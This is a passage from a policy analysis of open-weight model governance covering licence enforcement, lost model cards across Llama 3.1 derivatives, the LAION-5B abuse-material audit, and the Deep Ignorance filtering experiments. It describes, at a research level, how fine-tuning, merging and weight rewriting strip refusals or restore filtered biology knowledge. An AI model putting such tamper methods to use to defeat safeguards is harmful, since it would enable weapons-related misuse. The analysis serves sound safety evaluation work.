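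The policy could still bind someone who separately agreed to it, but people don't normally do so when they download a file from a public page. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them.

Putting the policy inside the licence helps, but perhaps not much. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain that under US law, breaking a licence "condition" can infringe copyright, while breaking a "covenant" is only a breach of contract. They think copyright probably does not protect model weights, because weights are functional and may lack a human author. If so, the developer has to rely on contract law, which is weak against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to its terms.

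Use-restricted licences have also lost ground. In March 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) described them as an emerging safety practice. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that 24.0% of licensed models on Hugging Face had RAIL licences that January. A year later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) put their share at 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licences, although the two papers' counts may not be fully comparable. Enforcement happens occasionally. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes a case in which Hugging Face staff cited a licence clause after removing a model related to Xi Jinping.

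### Four generations of Llama 3.1

The descendants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta chat model, illustrate how documentation drops out.

1. **Base model.** Meta's card, in a copy on Hugging Face, rules out illegal uses and anything that the licence or use policy prohibits. It also makes developers who fine-tune the model for other languages responsible for doing so safely.
2. **Fine-tune.** Arcee AI trained the model further to make Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, Meta's own safety tests no longer describe the model from this point on.
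3. **Merge.** A user called Joseph717171 merged SuperNova-Lite with Llama 3.1 8B, the version without Meta's chat training. Merging calculates a new set of weights from those of two or more models. Mixing in a model that never learned to refuse may weaken refusals again.
4. **Compressed copy.** Another user converted the merge to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and uploaded it as Hugging Face's *Triangle104/Llama-3.1-SuperNova-8B-Lite_TIES_with_Base-Q8_0-GGUF*. Its card begins with the conversion tool, refers readers to the "original model card", and then describes the merge.

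The "original" card here is the one for the merge. To find Meta's restrictions, a reader has to go from the copy's card to the merge's, then to Arcee's and finally to Meta's. If one of these pages is removed or doesn't name the model it was based on, the reader can't trace the chain any further.

Another user merged SuperNova-Lite with two other fine-tunes and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The model card is headed "Untitled Model (1)" and lists the merging method, the models used and their proportions. These details help readers trace the merged model's origins, but they don't show whether it still refuses harmful requests. The card also gives a re-upload of Meta's model as the base, so the link doesn't lead to Meta's own page.

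People who compress models sometimes copy the parent's card. The Hugging Face card for *Llama 3.1 8B Ultra Instruct GGUF* reproduces the card of the merge it came from, *Dampfinchen/Llama-3.1-8B-Ultra-Instruct*. That card is mainly a recipe for the merge. A hosting company's listing for the merge gives the licence as Llama 3, although the base model, Llama 3.1, has its own licence. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) observes that cards for derivative models often extend the base model's card. Reusing the parent's card preserves information, but it can mislead readers if the safety results come from tests of the parent.

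Compressed copies of models are widely downloaded. According to Longpre and colleagues, lmstudio-community, one of the groups that repackage other developers' models, received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any original developer, including DeepSeek at 9.6%.

### How often cards and licence terms disappear

Several groups have measured these losses across the platform. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examined 191,375 compact and derivative models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences from models into applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), by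 some of the same researchers, then checked whether permissive licences came with the required paperwork.

| What is missing or changed | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model has no card | 33% of 1.86 million models | Laufer and colleagues |
| Derivative has a different licence from its parent | 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs | Laufer and colleagues |
| Compact or derivative model names no upstream model | 46.5% of 191,375 | Lu and colleagues |
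| Compact or derivative model has no licence tag | 53.2% of 191,375 | Lu and colleagues |
| Model with a permissive label lacks the licence text | 95.8% of 4,077 | Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 |
| Application omits the model's copyright notice | 94% of 2,104 links where the model had the required paperwork | Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 |
| Application's licence conflicts with the model's | 35.5% of 362,424 links | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |

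Most models without a card have no known parent or derivatives. Derivatives usually have a card, but Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". When licences change, they tend to become more permissive. Gemma's licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, yet derivatives that change the licence most often switch to Apache or MIT. Anyone who later uses or builds on those derivatives then no longer sees the original restrictions on use.

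The 35.5% figure for applications needs more caution. Most of these conflicts involve a model whose licence restricts its use and an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of applications kept the restrictive type of licence. But the count depends on how the researchers interpret restrictive licences. Under a European Union compatibility table that does not cover these licences' special terms, just 3.2% of the same links conflict. Many of the applications may also load a model from Hugging Face when they run, without redistributing it, in which case it's less clear that they have to pass on its terms. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that use restrictions fail to reach the next user than that a third of applications break the law.

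Merged models are the hardest to trace. When an expert checked a sample of Lu and colleagues' automatic labels, the expert confirmed the labels for all the fine-tunes, adapters (small add-on files of weights) and compressed copies, but for only 55% of the merged or mixed models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that even informative cards often named the original base model instead of the model's immediate parent.

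### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card, which developers would fill in alongside the ordinary model card. It has three main parts.

**Heritage** covers the base model and its version, any merging, and any other model that influenced training. The developer states how that other model influenced training (for example, through synthetic data, distillation or AI feedback) and whether it affected the new model's skills, style or refusals.

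**Alignment provenance** is a record of how the developer trained the model to behave. For each training stage, the developer states whether the feedback came from people or another AI system, and how much of the AI feedback was checked by people.

Tests under realistic misuse record what the model does when someone asks for harmful help directly, rephrases the request, presents it as fiction, works up to it over several turns, or uses a known jailbreak. The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or a language model judged the answers.

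Anyone who modifies the model would have to update or replace its card. They could refer to the original model's card but not copy it word for word, and they would have to repeat the safety tests after a significant change. This would address the problem with the Llama descendants, whose cards contain recipes or links instead of test results. Chae and colleagues also designed the template to fit the documentation form used under the EU's AI Act.

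The template would be a clear improvement on a general warning for downstream developers, but it concentrates on the wrong tests for deliberate misuse of open weights. Most of the misuse section measures refusals, which an attacker can remove. A short part on open-weight risks does cover whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, how much effort that takes and which method works. However, the template does not require worst-case testing, and its example domains are medicine, law and finance, self-harm and child safety, but not biological weapons.

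### A licence that carries the card

Chae and colleagues also rewrote the Apache licence for models. Their version covers all the developer's relevant rights, so it does not depend on copyright alone. It includes Meta's Llama 4 use policy as an exhibit and lets the developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it. Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train and distribute another model must begin the new model's name with the original's, which would reveal some models' ancestry.

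In the draft, the model card replaces the notice file that Apache users already have to preserve. This is a sensible way to keep a card with a model when it is redistributed. A redistributor must state in a card that they changed the model and must keep the earlier card's attribution notices, but the draft does not require them to keep its safety information. Compliance with the existing duty to preserve notices is also poor among applications on GitHub, and a longer notice is unlikely to improve it.

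Another new clause disclaims any warranty about the origin or legality of the training data. Developers understandably want this protection, but it reduces the legal pressure on them to find out and disclose where their data came from, which is one purpose of the safety card.

### Signed and machine-readable provenance

Chae and colleagues suggest storing a model's lineage in a standard format that hosting platforms would pass on automatically whenever someone fine-tunes or re-uploads the model, so that documentation doesn't depend on people copying it by hand. Hugging Face already has a metadata field for the base model, but Jewitt and colleagues found in the 2026 audit that only 29.6% of all models declared one. Some of the rest are original models with no base model to declare.

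Chae and colleagues also propose that developers sign their cards cryptographically. A signature lets readers check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it since, but developers can still sign false statements. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that create a record during training. AIBoMGen records the datasets, software environment and digital fingerprints of the files, then signs the result. AICert uses a proof generated by the hardware to link the finished model to its training settings and data. Such records would make it harder to invent a model's history afterwards, but they depend on developers choosing to use the tools.

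For models without such records, researchers are trying to infer ancestry from the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests this on derivatives of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reconstructs whole family trees but assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which may not hold because people can keep intermediate models private. Weight comparisons also cannot identify a closed model that supplied training text, because outsiders don't have its weights.

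### Objections to the proposal

Chae and colleagues answer four objections, including that mandatory disclosure, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often costs a lot and helps few people. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, and that voluntary documentation may prevent stricter regulation. The reply fits a company choosing a model for its product, but it fits the many people who download ready-made compressed copies less well. Documentation also burdens small developers. The template has dozens of fields, and someone who merges models as a hobby is unlikely to test each merged model against jailbreaks. Software could fill in the heritage section and a language model could draft much of the rest, but someone would still have to run the tests.

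Model cards may also be biased, because developers write them and want their models to look good. Chae and colleagues expect selective disclosure to become harder when the card, use policy and licence have to agree. This is their weakest answer, because the same developer writes or chooses all three documents and can make them consistently flattering. Their suggestion of outside audits is more convincing, because it involves someone other than the developer.

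Safetywashing means making a system look safe through disclosures or scores that do not make it meaningfully safer. Chae and colleagues say that their template reduces this risk by having developers describe concrete behaviour. The template does this for cards that now contain only warnings, but one of its sample answers, that a model "refuses 95% of direct requests", applies only while the model's refusals are intact. The survey's method has a similar weakness, because a developer could raise a card's keyword count by adding boilerplate about danger and bias.

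Chae and colleagues concede that developers will struggle to detect violations and to sue across borders. They would rely partly on other pressures, including acknowledgement screens before download, user reports, reputation systems, and removal of models by hosting platforms. These measures could influence people who care about their accounts or reputations, but someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy would not see the acknowledgement screen.

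Chae and colleagues leave open whether better documentation would reduce misuse. They suggest comparing misuse rates over time between models with more and less complete governance, but acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to establish. Researchers would also need a way to count misuse on private computers.

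## Open training data: LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

Model cards rarely say much about training data, and few developers publish the data itself. The German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released an unusually large open dataset, LAION-5B, which lists about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. In December 2023 an outside researcher reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By then developers had trained popular image generators on the dataset, and thousands of derivative models were probably in circulation.

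LAION built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It collected image links and the text attached to each image, then used a machine-learning model to discard pairs in which the text didn't match the image. The dataset contains links rather than images, so anyone who trains a model on it first has to download the images.

The company Runway created version 1.5 of the open image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The documentation was better than usual. The model card, which survives in a copy on Hugging Face, lists LAION-5B as the training data and includes warnings that the dataset "contains adult material" and that the model is unfit for products without extra safety measures. LAION had warned that its web crawl included sexually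 explicit and disturbing images, and advised against using the dataset in products. But nobody had measured how much illegal material the dataset contained, so readers could not learn this from the warnings.

### How the audit worked

People had suspected a problem for some time. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes a LAION engineer who wrote in the group's public chat in 2021 that LAION had tried to remove such links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out." In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the entry was gone. The AI researcher Alex Champandard later found another troubling caption and alerted the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse.

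David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, began checking the dataset in September 2023. His study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. Thiel's team sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known material, so the researchers never had to view or store the images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, confirmed the matches where possible. The team also used software to look for abuse images missing from the lists, and sent the most likely candidates to the centre.

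The report counted 3,226 suspected items. Outside bodies had validated 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The report describes its result as "inherently a significant undercount", partly because many links had gone dead. Thiel said in an interview (Hendrix 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*) that about 30% of the links his team checked were already offline, and guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found.

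LAION (2024) disputes the higher guesses. It compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations, plus others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound, but it covers only material that these organisations already knew about, and LAION used exact hashes, which don't match images that have been altered even slightly. LAION adds that the 1,228 links Stanford had not counted were very likely dead. If so, nobody could have reached the images through those links in late 2023, but some of the links may still have worked when developers downloaded images to train their models.

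### Who can check training data

Thiel could analyze the dataset without a developer's permission because LAION had published it and the model card identified it. He told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because of this transparency. Besides the public data, the team needed access to PhotoDNA, a hash list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and a partner that could lawfully view the images. According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), AI developers in the United States and similar legal systems can obtain hashes but generally not the images, while members of the public can obtain neither.

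The law also makes it hard to test a finished model rather than its training data. Deliberately generating abuse images is illegal in the United States, so developers either test the model on harmless stand-in concepts or skip the test. Kale and colleagues note that even the hotlines that process reports of abuse are not allowed to test models this way. The police are, but they can lack the money or expertise. Open weights therefore help outsiders assess this risk less than most others, which makes access to the training data more important.

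| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset, or an index of it | Individual entries, the effect of filters, and later corrections | Which entries the developer actually used |
| A summary of its sources | Whether the named sources have known problems | Whether the developer scanned the data and what it removed |
| Nothing | The model's outputs, as far as the law allows | Everything about the data |

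With only the kind of training data summary that the European Union's AI Act now requires, Stanford's researchers would have known to look at web-crawled images but would have had no links to check.

Amazon's experience shows how little outsiders can do with a dataset they can't see. In 2025 the company reported hundreds of thousands of suspected child sexual abuse images found in data collected to train its models. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Amazon said that it removed the material before training and that its cautious scanning produced many false positives. Outsiders cannot verify either claim. Amazon also said it lacked details about where the images came from. Without those details, NCMEC could not trace the images or get them taken down, and it called the reports "inactionable."

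The Stanford Internet Observatory, by contrast, could give child-protection bodies the links themselves. Its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that removal of the source images was already under way when the report appeared. This is a concrete safety benefit of the open dataset, regardless of what happened to the models.

Amazon's reports also misled the public. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that label in the first half of 2025. Amazon sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-generated material, but journalists and politicians took the total as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. The misunderstanding went uncorrected until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026,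 and in July 2026 Kale and colleagues still gave a figure of more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for the same six months. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents could cause similar mistakes if its categories don't separate what a model produced from what a developer found in its data.

### The cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist instead of from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since security researchers normally warn the affected organisation before the press. But LAION had already received hints. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that developers had pointed to some of the images in online forums since April.

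LAION could not safely clean the dataset by deleting only the illegal links, because anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of them. Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first hoped just to remove the links, but concluded that the dataset needed a much larger overhaul.

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, in two versions. Filters removed about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from the other, which also excludes most adult material. This was far more than LAION had to remove, but it hid the illegal links among millions of harmless ones, so people who hold the old dataset can safely use the new one to clean their copies. LAION also removed links to private photos of children that Human Rights Watch had reported, and it asks downloaders to state their affiliation. It urged everyone with the old version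 to switch but cannot force them to.

The reissue corrected the dataset but did not change models already trained on it. Retraining on the cleaned data might not have solved the problem either. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although no training picture had shown both. In the same way, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine them. The Stanford report acknowledged this possibility and said that the abuse images probably also influenced the models' output, though not necessarily drastically. It was particularly concerned about repeated images of the same victims. Developers who want to prevent models from combining concepts in this way may therefore have to exclude whole categories of lawful images, much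 as some language-model developers filter out dangerous scientific knowledge.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the audit

Stanford's report recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safeguards be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Nine days after the report appeared, Thiel knew of no hosting platform that had removed such a model. He also told Hendrix that restricting the dataset made some sense, but that most of the harm came from the models.

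Runway's original copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Shortly before it disappeared, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an online safety group, found that people had downloaded it more than six million times in a month, making it the most popular image generator on the platform. Safety researchers writing for IEEE Spectrum had been asking Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, and at the end of August 2024 they found it gone. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model, and Runway did not respond. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) attributes the removal to Runway, citing TechCrunch.

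Copies were soon available on the same platform. Comfy-Org describes the file in its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* repository as "hash-identical" to Runway's original and says it is preserving the file for purposes such as testing older software. Another copy, with the original model card, was still online in August 2026. In the spring of 2025, Hugging Face showed 33,004 downloads in a month for a repository that, judging by its name, also holds Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its model card was empty, so people who found the model there did not see Runway's warning about adult material.

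Civitai, a site for sharing image models, continued to host Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. According to IEEE Spectrum, Civitai said that it did not know what data the model's developers had used and that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. The model card named LAION-5B, so Civitai could have learned the data source by reading it.

Civitai's experience shows that removing derivatives is no easier, because users can restore them faster than platforms coordinate their removal. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to depict real people. A July 2025 investigation by 404 Media found that hundreds of users had joined an effort to save the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, where it found about 5,000 models of real people who had not consented. The investigation covered sexual and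 other images of real people in general, and did not measure child abuse material.

Takedowns probably still help a little, because a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the model is hard to find. They don't affect anyone who has already saved a copy.

### Abuse images made with open models

There is good evidence that offenders use derivatives of open image models, but little evidence of how many abuse images these models produce. Kale and colleagues report that offenders fine-tune open models on their own computers, sometimes with real abuse images, and can make new images of specific victims. They also report that apps for "undressing" people in photos use open models. In late 2023, Thiel knew of at least five cases within a couple of months in which people had made explicit images of schoolchildren, apparently with models derived from Stable Diffusion.

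Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds and removes abuse material, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The increase is alarming, but the figures do not identify which models produced the images, so they cannot show how much Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its derivatives contributed. They also count only what the hotline found, so part of the rise could come from better detection.

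### Does publishing data punish openness?

One objection to publishing training data is that it spreads whatever is wrong with the data. LAION published a list that included working links to illegal images, and researchers who downloaded the full set of images unknowingly acquired abuse material. Thiel thought that a scrape of the entire web "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything". He also criticised how LAION had prepared the data, telling Hendrix that it could have filtered out all known abuse images while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

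Hash lists can't solve the copyright problem, because most copyrighted pictures are legal to view and nobody keeps a complete list of them. A German photographer who asked LAION to exclude his pictures received a bill for $979 on the grounds that his claim was unjustified. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images have sued Stability AI. Such disputes give developers a reason to keep their data secret. Thiel noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had some safety improvements but disclosed less about their training. If developers respond to audits by disclosing less, later audits will be harder to carry out.

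Undisclosed training data is not necessarily cleaner. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found possible abuse material in their training data and reported it to NCMEC. Meta scans its data but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. These companies may well have cleaned their data better than LAION did, but outsiders can check only LAION's work.

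Open developers would be at less of a disadvantage if closed developers also had to allow audits. Thiel favours making closed developers' datasets publicly auditable. A less drastic option is to give vetted bodies confidential access. Kale and colleagues want governments to arrange secure testing of models for this kind of abuse, and data audits could work similarly. Developers would have less reason to resist confidential access because it would avoid publishing harmful links and reduce the risk of lawsuits.

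A drawback of confidential audits is that vetted auditors would have to think of looking for the problem themselves. Stanford's audit began with a tip from a researcher who had no official role and had come across a caption in a public dataset. Auditors of an open-weight model would also have to finish before its release, whereas Stanford's audit came the year after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released.

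## Filtered training data: the Deep Ignorance models

LAION cleaned its dataset only after developers had trained models on the old version. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from a training set before training. They trained language models from scratch on the remaining data, then tried to teach them the removed material. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, published its filtering code and 18 versions of the models.

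Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals does not remove the underlying knowledge. A filtered model was not trained on the relevant documents, so an attacker also has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Because this safeguard is in the weights, it remains in re-uploaded copies even if they lose the model card and licence.

### How the team filtered the data

The team used two stand-ins for real weapons knowledge. These were WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, and 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics. A high score on WMDP-Bio suggests that a model may know more dangerous things, but doesn't show that it could help anyone build a weapon.

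The first stage of filtering used a list of about 6,000 terms that a language model had drawn from those papers. A program searched more than 400 million documents and kept those that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 91% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the remaining documents and kept harmless ones, such as advice to cover a cough to avoid spreading pathogens. Even when the team used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

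Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final phase used 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The strong filter discarded every document that the word list caught. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept caught documents that the classifier cleared.

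| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main phase | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final phase | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers judged separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General tests, average of four | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The team needed two tests because WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. For the multiple-choice test, the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the other test, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The general tests cover academic knowledge, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

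The filtered models scored close to chance on the second test but 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. They may have retained some knowledge of the subject or been good at spotting likely answers. Filtering barely reduced their general ability, although the word list removed a lot of harmless biology along with the targeted material.

### Attacks on the finished models

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on the collection of biology papers for about 10,000 steps (weight updates), totaling 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

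The team also tested circuit breaking, which developers apply after ordinary training to scramble a model's internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up. An unfiltered model with this protection returned to its old score after a little fine-tuning on the biology papers. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles removed the protection, though it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

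Filtering worked much less well when the information was in the prompt. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with helpful abstracts in the prompt.

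### How to report tamper resistance

Downstream developers and regulators can do little with a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" unless they also know the attack, the attacker's budget, the result and the capability that remains. Deep Ignorance reports all four for the filtered models.

| Attack | Budget | Result | Capability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on relevant papers | about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens; 17 hours on two data-centre chips | Score rises but stays below the unfiltered model's | Part of the missing knowledge |
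| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | same settings | No gain in biology | Only what the filter had missed |
| Relevant abstract in the prompt | one abstract per question | Score close to the unfiltered model's | Can use information that someone supplies |
| Fine-tuning plus abstract | both of the above | No defence holds, even with circuit breaking | Little protection remains |

A model card could include such a table, with results from the developer's own worst-case tests. The table would be much more informative than a refusal rate.

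Withstanding 10,000 steps is a large improvement on earlier methods, which typically failed within a few hundred, but those steps used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06% as many as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, the team says it is aiming for resistance rather than robustness and hopes this is enough against "data-scarce actors."

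Some of the publicity overstated the results. Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts," but the filtered models did learn some of the missing biology when the team trained them on it.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Because the models are public, other researchers could attack them too. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the measured benefit depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights a model has. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers, much as 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 both make 24, but some sets make a model learn faster during fine-tuning. An attacker can convert one set into another with little computation and no training or data. Rosati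 and colleagues did this to the unfiltered and strongly filtered models and fine-tuned each version on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

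On the training questions, the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide "little to no" tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because they ran each attack only three times and for far fewer steps than the original experiment. The rewritten filtered model also still scored 6 points below the published unfiltered one on new questions. But an attacker would choose the form that trains faster, so the original comparison probably overstated the protection.

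Their mathematical argument is more general. They define recovery time as the number of updates a specified attack needs to bring the model's average error on the target material below a chosen threshold. A guarantee against a family of attacks must hold for the fastest of them. They construct a model that contains no information about the target answers but recovers in a single update. So even if a model lacks the information at release, that alone cannot guarantee that an attacker will need a long time. A developer reporting tamper resistance should state which attacks it tried and how hard it searched for a faster one.

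In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) looked for a stronger defence. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Defence, largest model | Tokens needed to catch up |
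|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression reuses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. This multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. It caused almost no loss on general text, but the model also got somewhat worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a similar method, mixing deliberately false biology into the training data, and found no clear benefit.

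The 0.10 million tokens for plain filtering is far below the 305 million in the original experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical prose, which may require little more than learning its vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. The models also differed greatly in size. A tamper-resistance figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also states what counts as a successful attack.

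### Search, inference and general skills

The lead author has since become more pessimistic. On the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture." In 2025 the team played down the danger of supplying information in the prompt, arguing that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning relied too much on the chatbots of the time. AI agents speed up his programming enormously even though he can program without them, and they could help an attacker who already has the relevant papers in the same way.

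A more capable model might also infer what the filter removed. One reader of O'Brien's 2025 summary objected that a model could reconstruct the filtered knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry if someone asked for it indirectly. Preventing this would mean removing the basic science too, or weakening the model's ability to reason. The Deep Ignorance models are too small to settle the question, but the objection is plausible because image models can already combine features that never appeared together in their training pictures.

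Filtering works better for specialised facts than for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because it requires specialised knowledge but also draws on general programming skill, which developers want models to keep.

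Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent release, illustrates the difficulty. Baptista (2026) reports in Reuters that the Chinese company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, and still beat its predecessor. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks for testing cyberattacks.

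This is not a clean test of filtering from scratch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, with changes mainly in the later training. If so, the base may already have learned much of what Moonshot later tried to leave out. Still, a filter that lowers a model's score on a hacking test by 9.5 points is of limited use if the model is still among the best downloadable models for hacking.

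### Should developers publish their filters?

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mentioned filtering their training data for safety. None said precisely what they had removed, how much, what method they had used, or how they had checked the result.

Besides competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, companies have a safety reason to keep such filters secret. If attackers mainly lack good training material, publishing the removed documents would supply it. A detailed list of blocked terms could also help them search for it. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open because their subject was a harmless stand-in, yet even they withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution." This protection is modest, because a determined person could recreate much of the collection from the public web dataset they started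 with and the filtering code they published.

Publishing the rest of the work was still useful, because other developers can reuse the filter. Rosati and colleagues could also challenge the result because they had both the filtered models and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Outsiders can attack Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way now that its weights are public, but without the version that scored 90.5% they cannot check how much difference the safety measures made.

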